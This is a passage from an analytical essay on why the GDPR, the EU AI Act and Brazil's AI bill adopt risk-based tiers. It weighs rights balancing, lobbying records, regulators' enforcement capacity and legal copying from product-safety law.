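His example is a satirical magazine that called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court had ordered the magazine to pay damages of 12,000 marks, which the constitutional court considered a serious interference with free expression. It judged the first insult, which appeared among obviously silly nicknames, to be a moderate harm at most. If the other factors are equal, W is at least 4/2 = 2, and the magazine wins. The second insult was a serious harm, so W is 4/4 = 1, which is a stalemate, and the damages for that insult could stand.

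The same method gives different answers for different uses of AI. Rejecting job applicants by software alone might seriously interfere with their rights, while having to review the rejections might be only a light burden on the employer. W is then 4, so the applicants get human review. For spam filters, the harm is light and the burden is at least moderate, so W is at most 1/2. Policing might come out at 4/4, a stalemate, which on Alexy's account the legislature may decide either way. Weighing rights one use at a time therefore produces something that looks like a list. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* interprets the Act as this kind of balance, between the rights of people affected by AI and legitimate purposes, including companies' freedom to conduct business.

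If Alexy is right, parties can bargain over rights too, because a right already contains questions of degree: how serious the effect must be, how quickly a company must answer, and which competing interests count. The GDPR negotiators argued about all of these and kept the rights. This weakens the contrast between lists and rights that the negotiability explanation depends on. But weighing differs from bargaining, because a judge has to justify each grade with reasons, and Alexy's formula leaves out how stubborn a party is, which can decide the result of a negotiation.

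The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that balancing rights against other interests deprives them of their normative power. Alexy's *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality* replies that balancing has a rational structure, which it sets out as explicit rules. It also argues that, on a scale of 1, 2 and 4, a right's power grows more than proportionally as interference with it becomes more serious. This gives rights some protection, but it depends on who assigns the grades. Another critic, Ralf Poscher, suggested guaranteeing a minimum that no competing interest can touch. Alexy rejects this as a substitute for balancing because it would allow a serious restriction for a trivial reason as long as the minimum survived. Negotiators are familiar with fixed minimums, though, and the bans in the AI Act work much like one.

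Möller wants to drop the word "trumps", since nobody thinks that the right to property or to private life defeats every interest that conflicts with it. He argues that Dworkin's ideas about dignity can instead explain why balancing matters. Columbia Law School's *Jamal Greene Shows How Rights Go Wrong* summarises Greene's related complaint that American courts turn complex disputes into contests that one right must win. Greene would rather settle them by political compromise. If rights look indivisible mainly because of how some courts and campaigners talk about them, then they look more indivisible in some countries than in others.

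### Why the compromise is called risk-based

The six-use example doesn't explain why negotiators would describe their list in terms of risk. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, gives a political answer. Governments can "appease citizens and the international community" by banning the technologies that powerful and vocal groups consider unacceptable, and they can let companies develop new products freely by leaving low-risk systems alone. Tiers therefore offer something to both sides.

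Risk also gives both sides a reason they can defend for each cut. A minister can more easily justify dropping spam filters from the list because they are harmless than because companies complained. Vague terms make agreement easier too. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major framework has yet defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms. Two parties can therefore sign a text that promises to keep risks acceptable while expecting different things from it, and leave regulators and standards bodies to settle the disagreement.

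Fry relies mostly on public arguments for tiers. A 2021 report for the consultancy Ernst & Young and Trilateral Research argued that proportionate rules would let policymakers protect people without unduly impeding the benefits of AI. Australia's industry department later wrote that a risk-based approach lets low-risk AI "operate freely". Fry takes the similarity as a sign that industry is promoting the idea. It could equally mean that both found the same argument convincing, since Fry also traces risk-based regulation to Britain in the 1990s, when policymakers were already using it to reduce the burden on businesses and direct scarce resources.

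The claim is more convincing about companies than about citizens. Business groups welcomed the AI Act's tiers, but Access Now opposed them from the start, and a ban on a few practices did not change its position. Governments may need to satisfy only voters, who follow these debates less closely than campaigners do, but Fry cites no survey of voters.

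## Lobbying records

Fry infers that industry promotes risk tiers from the similar arguments that companies and governments make for them. Lobbying records are better evidence because they show who asked for what, and when. But a law can contain what a company requested even if the request had no effect. Officials may have already planned to include it, several governments may have wanted the same change, or the wording may come from an older law. A fair test has to compare the text before and after each request and count the requests that failed.

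### Replies, letters and registers

Before proposing a law, the European Commission usually asks the public for comments, often with a questionnaire, and publishes the replies. Researchers can count the replies, but the Commission chooses the questions and only interested people answer. Journalists and campaigners obtain companies' letters through freedom of information requests. The letters usually have dates and make detailed requests, but they leave out phone calls and other conversations. Since December 2014, European commissioners and senior officials have also had to publish a list of their meetings with lobbyists. Each entry gives the date, the organisation and the subject, but not what anyone asked for. The requirement began almost three years after the Commission proposed the GDPR, so it doesn't cover early meetings about that law.

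The most useful letters on the GDPR are those that Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, obtained from two ministries and from the Dutch mission in Brussels, which negotiated the Regulation. Kreiken (2016), writing for the group in *The Lobby-tomy*, counts more than 150 documents and finds only three clearly in favour of more data protection, two of which Bits of Freedom had sent itself. Kreiken considers one-third of the documents clearly bad for data protection, but admits that such judgements are not exact.

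The number of letters is a poor measure of how many companies held a view. Microsoft sent none of the letters in the collection, but it belonged to nine of the sixteen trade associations behind the letter from the Industry Coalition for Data Protection (2014). Intel sent its own letter and also belonged to DIGITALEUROPE, a member of the same coalition.

### DIGITALEUROPE's requests and the final GDPR

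On 6 September 2013, DIGITALEUROPE, which represents the digital technology industry, emailed the Dutch negotiator a paper on the risk-based approach (DIGITALEUROPE, 2013). The group complained that the draft was "too binary", because it applied either in full or not at all, and argued that companies were best placed to judge the risks of their own processing. The table compares five of the group's requests with the Commission's proposal and the final Regulation.

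| Subject | Commission's proposal, 2012 | Request, 2013 | Final Regulation, 2016 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach notification | Tell the authority of every breach, and people of those likely to affect them adversely | Tell either only of serious breaches, and of none if the data were encrypted | Tell the authority unless a risk is unlikely, and people if the risk is high | Granted for people, mostly refused for authorities |
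| Data protection officers | Public bodies, companies with 250 or more employees, and companies whose main business involves monitoring people | No duty based on size alone | Public bodies, and organisations whose main business involves large-scale monitoring or large-scale use of sensitive data | Granted |
| Prior consultation of the authority | High degree of specific risks, or where the authority requires it | Only for some legal grounds, and never for processing based on consent or contract | High risk in the absence of mitigating measures, on any legal ground | Mostly refused |
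| Consent | "Explicit" | "Unambiguous" | "Unambiguous", but "explicit" for sensitive data and a few other cases | Granted |
| Definition of personal data | Broad, with location data and online identifiers as examples | Identifiers count only if they can identify someone in combination with other information | Much the same as in 2012 | Refused |

Even the successful requests are weak evidence of influence. Governments had criticised company size as a criterion since 2012, so DIGITALEUROPE was repeating their objection. The 1995 data protection directive already used the word "unambiguous", so the request for that word would have kept the existing standard. The Commission's proposal already excused companies from telling people about breaches of properly protected data.

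Other companies wanted looser rules on consent. The telecoms company Tele2 told Dutch officials that consent should not need a statement or a positive action, a change that could have let websites treat continued browsing as agreement. The final Regulation requires a statement or a positive action.

The costliest clause for industry became stricter during negotiation. DIGITALEUROPE objected to fines of up to 2% of a company's annual worldwide turnover and wanted regulators to use them only after other measures had failed. The final text sets the maximum at 4% and lets regulators impose a fine without trying other measures first. If lobbying had decided the outcome, penalties would be the part one would least expect to become stricter.

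Industry also failed to narrow the GDPR's safeguards on profiling, the right that matters most to a rejected job applicant. In January 2014 TechAmerica Europe, an association of American-owned companies, asked the Dutch government to limit these safeguards to cases that "severely" affect people. It thought the article should cover clearly unfair or discriminatory practices, such as refusing someone insurance. The final Article 22 sets a lower threshold, applying to decisions with legal or "similarly significant" effects.

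The best evidence that lobbyists influenced a text comes from the European Parliament. Kreiken cites LobbyPlag, a website that compared companies' proposals with the amendments politicians filed and found passages copied word for word. Matching wording is stronger evidence of influence than matching ideas, which people can easily reach independently. Although lobbyists influenced particular amendments, Parliament eventually voted against much of what they wanted. It adopted a text that Kreiken considers more protective of citizens.

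### Who asked first?

EU ministers told their officials to write a stronger risk-based approach into the GDPR on 6 and 7 December 2012. Nine months later, DIGITALEUROPE sent an email welcoming the idea, which was already "being discussed in the Council right now". Kreiken regards the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank with corporate members, as one of the most important promoters of the approach. But the think tank sent its position paper to the Dutch justice ministry in March 2013 and launched its risk framework in January 2014, both too late to explain the ministers' decision. Its campaign may still have kept the idea alive or influenced its details.

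The closest match between a request and a redraft involves Intel. The company met the Dutch negotiator on 12 December 2012, five days after the ministers' meeting ended, and sent its papers that evening. Intel's *Key points on the Proposed EU Data Protection Regulation* (2012) asked for three changes that are easy to trace:

- Companies should tell the authority only about breaches "likely to adversely affect" people, the test that already applied to telling the people themselves.
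- The 24-hour deadline for reporting a breach should go.
- Companies should not have to ask the people affected for their views on an impact assessment.

The Irish Presidency's redraft of 28 January 2013 made the first and third changes and extended the deadline to 72 hours. The Council's footnotes name other governments behind both changes, and not the Netherlands. Without these footnotes, a reader could reasonably conclude that Intel had written part of the law in less than seven weeks, but they make this much less likely. The threshold came from the e-Privacy Directive. Intel may also have visited other governments, but its email to the Dutch official is not evidence of that.

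Intel's list also differs from what people now call a risk-based approach. In its summary of key points, Intel asked for "accountability", meaning that the law should set objectives and check results afterwards instead of prescribing procedures in advance. Like a risk-based approach, this would have meant fewer records and notifications, which may be why companies could adopt the language of risk so easily once ministers were using it.

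Kreiken reports that American firms were already telephoning Commission staff before the proposal came out in January 2012, and that Viviane Reding, the commissioner responsible, called it the most aggressive campaign she had encountered. Nobody published what the callers asked for. The proposal limited impact assessments to risky processing, which the callers may have welcomed, but industry then attacked the same text as too prescriptive.

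In a 2012 letter to parliament, the Dutch government regretted that the general duty to ensure compliance applied in full to small entrepreneurs and sometimes even to private citizens, and that this would burden the supervisory authorities. "A risk based approach would have been better," it wrote. The government made these arguments about cost and enforcement capacity before companies sent most of the letters in the collection. Kreiken accepts that officials may have settled their position before the letters came, but points out that the Dutch position also resembled the letters on other subjects, including health data and direct marketing.

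Companies also disagreed about the GDPR. Political scientists who studied the lobbying found that banks and retailers had particular reasons to oppose it, but that a larger and more varied group of firms, with greater lobbying resources, supported it. This finding can be consistent with Kreiken's three letters in favour of more protection, because a company can support a single European law in place of 28 national ones and still ask for lighter duties in it, as DIGITALEUROPE and Intel both did.

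### Lobbying for levels and lobbying over what they cover

A company can ask for a law to sort cases into risk tiers, or it can accept the tiers and ask to be placed in a lower one. Only the first kind of request could explain why a law has tiers. Most of the GDPR letters made neither request and asked only for obligations to scale with risk.

On 26 September, the online advertising association IAB Europe (2014) proposed adding references to low and medium risk to the draft Regulation, alongside those to high risk, so that the heaviest duties would apply where the potential harm was greatest. It wrote that the draft confused leaks that are likely but harmless with leaks that are unlikely but damaging. The Council had just abandoned its experiment with three levels, and the final Regulation has no medium class.

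In the same letter, IAB Europe disputed what counted as high-risk. The draft's preamble listed predicting people's preferences and interests as an example of risky processing, alongside processing data on health and criminal convictions. Online advertising depends on such predictions, and IAB Europe wanted the example deleted or limited to profiling with legal or significant effects. That request failed too, and the final preamble still lists preferences and interests without that limit.

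The Industry Coalition for Data Protection similarly tried to move its members' business out of the strict rules, arguing that the article on automated decisions should not cover profiling with pseudonymous data, which identify people by code instead of name. The final Regulation encourages companies to replace names with codes, but it treats the coded data as personal data and does not exempt such profiling from Article 22.

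*Shifting battlegrounds* (2026) found the same interest in boundaries on a larger scale, using a statistical method that groups documents by topic to analyse all the lobby documents from two consultations on the GDPR. Firms first tried to influence what the legislation would include and exclude, and later turned to the more specific interests of other groups. Companies can argue over the scope of any kind of law, including a rights-based one, so finding such arguments in the AI Act's records does not show that they wanted risk tiers.

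### The consultation on the AI Act

The Commission consulted the public on its White Paper from February to June 2020. By then it had already proposed to limit new duties to high-risk AI. Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2023), in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!*, report 1,216 replies from 49 countries, with Germany and Belgium together supplying a third. Their percentages count all the replies:

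- On whether the EU needed a new law, 37.75% said that it did, 29.19% thought that existing law might have gaps, and 2.63% considered existing law sufficient.
- On whether compulsory requirements should apply only to high-risk AI, 37.66% agreed, 27.22% disagreed and 18.17% had another opinion.
- On the White Paper's definition of high risk, 21.63% agreed, 4.52% disagreed and 63.08% gave no answer.

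Fewer than two in five respondents supported the high-risk threshold, though more supported it than opposed it. The support for the definition is even less informative, because almost two-thirds of respondents skipped the question. The Commission held another consultation later that year, in which 90% of those who discussed the threshold wanted to limit duties to high-risk AI. That consultation received only 131 valid replies, and Grozdanovski and De Cooman could not establish how many of them discussed the threshold.

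Their main criticism is that the Commission asked people to endorse its definition of high risk instead of asking for their own. They infer that the consultation served to confirm an approach the Commission intended to follow anyway. They add that respondents who wrote their own comments generally preferred rules for each sector, while the Commission proposed one law for all of them. They did not see some of the material the Commission relied on, including an external study, five closed expert webinars and more than 450 position papers attached to the replies. This material may have contained better evidence, but outsiders cannot check it.

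If the criticism is right, it weakens the lobbying explanation as well as the Commission's case, because a consultation that only confirmed the design cannot have produced it. Some changes do match the comments. Respondents found a division into high-risk and other AI too simple, and the 2021 bill had four levels. But Germany's Data Ethics Commission had published a five-level scheme before the consultation opened.

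Political scientists have used the same questionnaire to compare what different groups wanted. They excluded private citizens, organisations outside the EU and anonymous replies, leaving a sample of 505. For each organisation, they averaged the answers to six questions about the dangers of AI, and to six more about compulsory requirements such as good training data, record-keeping and human oversight. The scale ran from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important).

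| Respondents | Concern about AI | Importance of requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and business associations | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than everyone else and wanted looser rules, but they still rated the requirements as important. Technology companies and other businesses had similar views on the requirements. The gap between businesses and everyone else was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector, where companies had more to lose.

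None of the six questions about requirements covered whether the law should sort systems by risk, so the scores measure only how strict respondents wanted the duties to be. An employers' federation could call human oversight very important and then lobby to keep most hiring software out of the class where oversight is compulsory. Finding out whether companies did that requires looking at their requests about particular products.

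### General-purpose models and the high-risk tier

In 2022, OpenAI told EU officials that its language model GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although customers could use it for high-risk purposes, according to documents that *Time* obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests and published in June 2023. *Time* also reported that Microsoft and Google had argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply a model to a dangerous use, rather than on those that build it.

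The final Act roughly matches OpenAI's position that a general-purpose model is not high-risk merely because someone could build hiring software with it. But the Commission's 2021 bill classified systems by their intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose, so OpenAI was defending the original design against proposals to widen it. Legislators also added separate duties for general-purpose models. The companies therefore avoided the high-risk class but still got new rules, which suggests that they had real but limited influence.

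Governments lobbied over the same boundary on behalf of companies. Ebers, citing the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, reports that France and Germany successfully pressed for a threshold that would spare France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. The Act sets that threshold for "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ arithmetical operations in training. Both governments wanted to support domestic firms, so this is evidence of industrial policy as well as lobbying. Here, too, the dispute was about where to draw the line between tiers that were already in the bill.

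### Industry's case against the tiers

The trade association CCIA Europe commissioned a study attacking the AI Act's risk tiers, which suggests that companies did not simply get the tiers they wanted. It announced the study in a 2024 press release, *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes*. The study was an early version of *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. In the published paper, Ebers says that the views are his own.

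The paper supports regulating AI by risk but argues that the Act does it badly. The Act's closed categories cover harmless tools and can miss risky ones. A robot that keeps elderly people company may fall outside the high-risk class because it is not legally a medical device, even if it affects their mental health.

Ebers also argues that a risk-based law should weigh benefits, and that the Act considers only harms. Some medical software diagnoses more accurately than simpler programs, although nobody can fully explain its results. The EU's medical device rules let a manufacturer show that the benefits outweigh such a risk, but it is unclear whether the AI Act does. The objection is reasonable for medical software, because patients bear the risk and may also benefit, but it is weaker for hiring, where the employer saves money and the applicant is harmed by mistakes.

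The third complaint, about evidence, draws on Grozdanovski and De Cooman. The Commission admitted that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and according to Ebers no official document explains how it chose the areas in Annex III. Parliament and the Council then added more entries with little or no justification. Ebers concludes that the categories are a political compromise and largely arbitrary. The criticism is fair, but requiring a documented record of harm before a use is listed would favour companies. They need not keep records until a use is listed, so many uses would never qualify.

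Ebers's paper argues that risk-based regulation is "generally ill-suited" to protecting fundamental rights, because an act either violates a right or does not, and because an average level of risk for society can hide a serious injury to one person. This argument would suit Access Now better than a trade association. The press release mentions overregulation, legal uncertainty and compliance costs, but not this argument.

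Leufer and Hidvegi say that industry celebrated the Act's risk-based approach. This is compatible with companies' objections to the Act, because they mostly like the principle that duties should depend on risk but object to particular tiers that are wide, rigid or expensive. About 150 executives made such objections in an open letter after Parliament adopted its stricter version in June 2023, while BusinessEurope praised the narrower high-risk class in the Council's text. Companies that support a "risk-based approach" therefore may not support a fixed list, and may even be arguing against one.

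CCIA Europe's requests for the next stage were mostly about the contents of the tiers. It wanted the Commission's AI Office to refine the high-risk uses and update the threshold for systemic risk using better evidence. It also wanted the code of practice to specify which systemic risks companies had to assess. The final code lists four compulsory risks, which is close to the clarity CCIA Europe had asked for a year earlier. But independent experts wrote the code, and CCIA Europe's statement did not say which risks it should list.

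## Regulators' statements and enforcement capacity

The UK's data protection regulator, like trade associations, complained that the draft GDPR was too detailed, and added that nobody would pay to enforce such a law. The enforcement-capacity explanation starts from this objection. A regulator that cannot police every use of a technology wants a rule that lets it choose which uses to police.

### Choosing whom to inspect

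Suppose 5,000 employers use hiring software, and the regulator has ten inspectors who can each examine 20 employers a year. Together they can examine 200, or 4%. The regulator could pick the 200 at random, wait for complaints, or start with the employers most likely to do serious harm. *Really Responsive Risk–Based Regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) reports that regulators in several countries were increasingly choosing by risk, to "manage their resources and their reputations". Under the paper's definition, the regulator estimates how likely a firm is to break the rules and how much a violation would set back the regulator's objectives, then targets its enforcement accordingly.

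Julia Black's *Risk-based regulation* compares eleven regulators in four countries, covering the environment, food safety, financial markets, and health and safety. It points out that regulators using this method take risks themselves, because they must decide how much of each danger to tolerate. A regulator that visits only the 200 largest of 5,000 employers accepts that some of the other 4,800 will break the law unnoticed. Baldwin and Black's *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation* (2016) calls such choices "inescapably normative and political".

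Henry Rothstein, Michael Huber and George Gaskell give a less flattering account in *A Theory of Risk Colonization* (2006). They separate risks to society, such as unsafe food, from risks to the institutions that manage them, such as blame and loss of legitimacy. No regulator can prevent every harm, and after a failure it has to explain itself. It can then say, in the language of risk, that it assessed the dangers, put its staff where they were greatest and knowingly accepted a small chance of trouble elsewhere. On this theory, organisations adopt risk language partly to defend themselves, whether or not it improves their choices.

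A regulator may ask for more discretion because it lacks staff or because it fears blame. If it only lacks staff, it should accept detailed duties when it gets the money to carry them out, but if it fears blame, it should want discretion whatever its budget.

Neither account alone explains why a law would have risk tiers. A law can impose the same duties on all 5,000 employers it covers even if inspectors visit only 200 of them. The OECD's *Regulating for effectiveness* recommends using risk analysis to direct inspections. A rejected job applicant keeps a legal claim against an employer that nobody inspects but may have none against an employer that the law exempts.

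Some laws create work for the regulator as well as for companies. If employers must report every data breach or ask permission for something, the regulator has to process every report and answer every request. It can't choose which of these cases to handle, so these are the clauses it should want to limit to higher-risk cases.

### The Information Commissioner's letter

Christopher Graham, who enforced UK data protection law as Information Commissioner during the GDPR negotiations, objected to the draft. On 1 November 2012 a committee of MPs endorsed his verdict that the system "cannot work" and was "a regime which no-one will pay for", according to the UK Parliament's *EU Data Protection framework proposals report published* (2012). Five weeks later, EU ministers told their officials to strengthen the risk-based approach. Unlike many of the company letters, Graham's complaint came early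 enough to influence the ministers, but the motive given in the Council's papers was the cost to companies.

The ICO's *Data protection reform*, dated 22 January 2013, argued that a more risk-based law would let authorities "maximise their effectiveness by focussing on high-risk data processing".

Graham repeated the argument in a letter to the justice secretary, Chris Grayling, on 24 May 2013, quoted in part by the legal news service Out-Law News (2013). He wrote that without significant extra resources, his office would have to stop advising companies and intervening where the risk justified it, and would instead spend its time on prior checks, breach notifications and mandatory fines. He feared it would be less effective if it could "no longer be selective on the basis of a regulatory risk-based judgment". He added that his was one of the best-resourced authorities in the EU, so others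 would struggle more.

Duane Morris' *Progress Report on the Revision of New European Data Laws* (2013), a law firm's summary, lists his specific objections:

- Companies would have to report all breaches, and not only those that posed a significant risk.
- Some international transfers of data would need prior authorisation for the first time.
- Authorities would have little discretion over fines, which would punish failures of process more than risks to privacy.

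He also criticised the "consistency mechanism", through which national authorities would settle cross-border cases together, as insufficiently risk-based. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO demands more resources or less burdensome new EU DP regime* explains that companies could deal with a single authority in the country of their headquarters, and that many had their European headquarters in the UK. Most of the extra work he feared would therefore have come from companies and other authorities rather than from individuals using their rights. The capacity explanation predicts that a regulator will attack these clauses.

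The Commission's proposal also threatened the office's income. Companies had to notify the ICO of their data processing, however harmless, and pay a fee, which brought in £16 million in the previous financial year. The Commission wanted to abolish notification to save companies money. Graham later told MPs that the change would send "£18 million of income down the tubes", according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Science & Technology Committee*. He thought that government funding might compromise the office's independence. A universal duty with a fee attached can therefore fund a regulator, although the capacity explanation usually treats universal duties as a drain on regulators.

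Grayling forwarded the letter to Viviane Reding, the responsible commissioner. Reding (2013) replied on 6 June that several of the ICO's points did not match the proposal and that authorities would have "wide discretion" over fines. The European Data Protection Supervisor had told Parliament in March that authorities needed more freedom to decide whether to fine at all, which suggests that Graham was partly right. But Reding was right that the Council was already working on risk. The Irish Presidency had limited breach reporting in January, so the May letter cannot have caused that change.

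In *Is 'Data Protection Regulation' really too much of a burden?*, the law professor Douwe Korff gives the letter a much more hostile reading. He objects that companies would judge whether their own failures were serious enough to report, and he doubts that sifting out minor reports would take the office long. He also calculates that the office cost about 25p per citizen a year and complains that Graham wasn't asking for serious money. He concludes that the Commissioner simply did not like enforcing the law.

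Korff wrote quickly and with little sympathy, but money doesn't explain everything Graham wanted. The letter makes the change of approach depend on resources, but the January paper does not. It asks for "more discretion over the use of sanctions" because fines are not always the solution. *Christopher Graham’s Brave New World of Privacy Enforcement*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes him as saying that "less is more" and that a law nobody enforces harms privacy by undermining confidence. He would probably have asked for flexibility even with a full budget. That fits the theory of Rothstein and his co-authors, though Graham may have believed that advice works better than punishment.

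The January paper supported "more effective rights for individuals" and a high standard of consent, so Graham was not asking for weaker rights in general. But it warned that the "right to be forgotten" would lead people to expect protection that authorities could not deliver, especially against companies outside the EU. This applied the capacity argument to a right rather than to a company's duties. The argument failed, and the final Regulation includes a right to erasure.

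### The Supervisor and the other European authorities

Companies often quoted regulators on risk. In its August 2013 paper, DIGITALEUROPE cited Graham's letter twice and warned that companies would send authorities enough impact assessments to "paralyse them". Bits of Freedom's *The lobby-tomy 7* (2016) found that another industry coalition strongly agreed with Peter Hustinx, then the European Data Protection Supervisor, that data protection works best when it follows a risk-based approach. EDRi thought that Graham was helping large companies to undermine the law, though in DIGITALEUROPE's paper, at least, it was the lobbyists who borrowed from the regulator.

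In the EDPS's *Data protection reform package* (2013), sent to Parliament's civil liberties committee on 15 March, Hustinx welcomed the Council's idea of more detailed duties for riskier processing and less prescriptive ones elsewhere. But he opposed amendments that would have protected people only against the riskiest processing, because "risk is inherent to any data processing". He wanted the duty to design systems with data protection in mind, for example, to apply to everyone.

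He also defended duties that would make work for authorities:

- Companies should consult the authority before risky processing, though the procedure could be lighter. A company with a data protection officer could start as soon as it had notified the authority, without waiting for a reply.
- A company with such an officer should still have to assess the impact of risky processing, contrary to the Irish Presidency's January draft.
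- Companies should keep enough records for an authority to verify how they control their processing.

Hustinx wanted to save effort mostly in enforcement. He called authorities' freedom to decide on penalties an "indispensable element of a consistent and scalable enforcement scheme". He also opposed long lists of situations in which a company's interests would or wouldn't outweigh a person's rights, because nobody could foresee every case.

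His successor, Giovanni Buttarelli, went further in calling for simplicity when the closing talks began in 2015. The EDPS's *Europe's big opportunity* (2015) proposed a text almost 30% shorter than the average of the three institutions' versions. Its model was EU competition law, where authorities rigorously enforce a fairly small body of rules. Buttarelli recommended requiring impact assessments and breach reports to the authority only where people's rights and freedoms were at risk, citing his office's experience of supervising the EU institutions.

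The governments' October 2014 draft required breach reports only for "high" risk. As worded, Buttarelli's test would have brought authorities more reports than that draft, even though it looks like a regulator asking for less work. The final Regulation is close to his version.

The national authorities wanted both scalable duties and equal protection in early 2013, more than a year before their joint statement, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU DP Regulations likely to take a more risk-based approach*. Maxwell reported that Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, who chaired both the French authority and the Article 29 Working Party, warned a French parliamentary commission that relying too heavily on risk could undermine fundamental rights.

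### The Brazilian authority's proposals

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, commented on the AI bill in May 2024, while Senator Eduardo Gomes was rewriting it. The ANPD's *PL 2338* (2024) sets the senator's text beside the authority's preferred wording and gives reasons for each change. The ANPD also sought the role of coordinating AI regulation, describing itself as the most suitable body. It asked for guarantees of independence, including fixed terms for the directors of whichever authority the government chose.

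On rights, the ANPD wanted to move back towards the 2023 bill. Gomes's draft offered people affected by systems with relevant legal effects a right to human "supervision" of decisions. The ANPD considered supervision a duty of good management for companies, not a right that individuals could claim. It proposed a right to human intervention or review, still subject to context and risk, and a right to request a review of the system's decisions. None of these rights depended on whether the system was high-risk.

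The ANPD proposed deleting all 14 high-risk contexts named in Gomes's draft, including recruitment and credit scoring, and instead classifying each system by its context, its purpose, and the likelihood and severity of harm. Companies would make the initial classification, and the ANPD would issue guidance and could publish lists of uses that were or were not high-risk. It said the change would bring greater legal certainty and faster assessments, and it worried that abstract examples would contradict the law's own criteria.

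| Regulator | What should vary with risk | What should not depend on a risk tier | Powers it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO, 2013 | Breach reports and compliance procedures | Effective individual rights, a high standard of consent | More choice over fines |
| EDPS, 2013 and 2015 | Detail of duties, breach reports, impact assessments | Individual rights, core principles, data protection by design | More choice over fines, room to issue guidance |
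| ANPD, 2024 | Which systems count as high-risk | Review and human intervention where legal effects are relevant | To write the high-risk lists and group complaints |

All three regulators wanted more discretion, and none asked lawmakers to reserve individuals' rights for a risk tier. The final text from Brazil's Senate did so anyway and kept a list of high-risk uses. Enforcement capacity therefore poorly explains the outcome in Brazil, where the regulator that hoped to run the scheme opposed both features. It better explains the GDPR's breach notification rule, for which regulators asked for a threshold.

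### The work that tiers create

Risk tiers also require staff to explain what each class covers, write technical standards for the systems in it and deal with companies that dispute their classification. The ANPD's plan would have made the authority responsible for much of this work, with a public consultation and hearing before each new rule.

The European Commission justified postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties partly by the late appointment of national authorities and the lack of standards. Limited enforcement capacity should have made tiers attractive to regulators, but it left the main tier unusable on its original starting date. This weakens the argument that anyone chose tiers because they are easy to administer, but doesn't refute it, since officials may have underestimated the work.

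Tiers could still save regulators effort in the long run. Deciding once that software for ranking job applicants is high-risk takes less work than judging the software of each of 5,000 employers. The guidance takes a lot of work to write but serves every later case, while breach reports and requests for permission keep arriving every year. The savings depend on who checks the borderline cases. Negotiators dropped the prior review of exemption claims that Parliament had wanted in the AI Act, which reduced the authorities' workload and spared companies a delay. It is unclear from the drafts which of these mattered more.

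A fixed tier also limits a regulator's discretion. Once a legislature has listed hiring, credit and schooling, an authority cannot easily announce that it will ignore one of them. This may suit a regulator that wants protection from blame, since the legislature chose the list. The ANPD objected to a statutory list, as one would expect of a regulator that wants to be selective.

### Rights as a way to share the work

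Rights can reduce a regulator's work by letting people enforce the law themselves. If rejected applicants can demand an explanation from the employer, or sue, many disputes never reach the regulator. But if every applicant can also demand that the regulator investigate, it can receive more complaints than it can handle. In the example above, suppose each of the 5,000 employers rejects 200 people a year and one in a hundred complains. The regulator would receive 10,000 complaints a year but have the staff for only 200 inspections.

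Both Supervisors supported letting associations complain or go to court on people's behalf, Hustinx in 2013 and Buttarelli in 2015. Buttarelli's reason was that individuals faced "clear obstacles" to redress. One case brought by an association can replace hundreds of separate complaints. But Hustinx opposed letting individuals trigger the consistency mechanism, because he thought this would make the mechanism unworkable. He argued that they should always be able to go to their own national courts instead. To save resources, the ANPD proposed that the authority could analyse complaints in aggregate and respond to them in a standard way. Applicants would keep the right to complain but might not get an individual investigation.

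A regulator can also create tiers in its own queue without any change in the law. The ICO proposed to prioritise complaints about access to information held by public bodies if they met any one of several criteria. The UK Government's *Government response to ICO consultation on prioritising access to information complaints* urged the ICO to drop the criteria, arguing that equality of access was fundamental to the law and that a "rigid, two-tier system" had no statutory basis. The government was not a neutral party, since people often complain about its own departments. Under the proposal, everyone would have kept the same legal right, but some people would have waited longer than others for the regulator to enforce it.

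## Comparing laws across countries: evidence of copying

If risk tiers spread because drafters copy older or foreign laws, they need no deadlock, lobbyist or short-staffed regulator to explain them.

The idea of a legal transplant, a rule that moves from one country or people to another, comes from the Scottish legal historian Alan Watson and his book *Legal Transplants* (1974). Watson drew heavily on the history of Roman law and argued that law changed mainly through borrowing, even between societies with little in common. The legal theorist Pierre Legrand later objected that only a rule's words move, because judges and officials in the new country give them a different meaning.

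The modern version is the "Brussels effect", a term that *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) traces to a 2012 paper by Anu Bradford. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, explains that other governments may use an EU law as a template, or companies may follow EU rules everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more. There is some evidence that companies are doing this with AI rules. According to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026), a study of 2,973 companies found that 47% of those citing the AI Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU. But only governments' use of EU law as a template can explain why another country's law has tiers. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, call this the "blueprint channel" and think it more likely where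 a country already has the same issue on its agenda for similar reasons.

### From product safety to AI

The preamble to the AI Act says that the Act's rules should be consistent with the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common product safety system, which dates from 2008. The copying therefore doesn't have to be inferred from similar wording. Four parts of the Act come from that system.

| Element | In product-safety law | In the AI Act |
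|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment | Before selling a product, the manufacturer shows that it meets the legal requirements, alone or with an outside body | Providers do the same for high-risk systems, mostly alone |
| Harmonised standards | European standards bodies write technical specifications, and the law presumes that a product following them complies | The same presumption applies to high-risk systems |
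| CE marking | The manufacturer marks the product and can then sell it throughout the EU | Providers mark high-risk systems, digitally if necessary |
| Market surveillance | National authorities check products already on sale and can order their withdrawal | National authorities have similar powers over AI systems |

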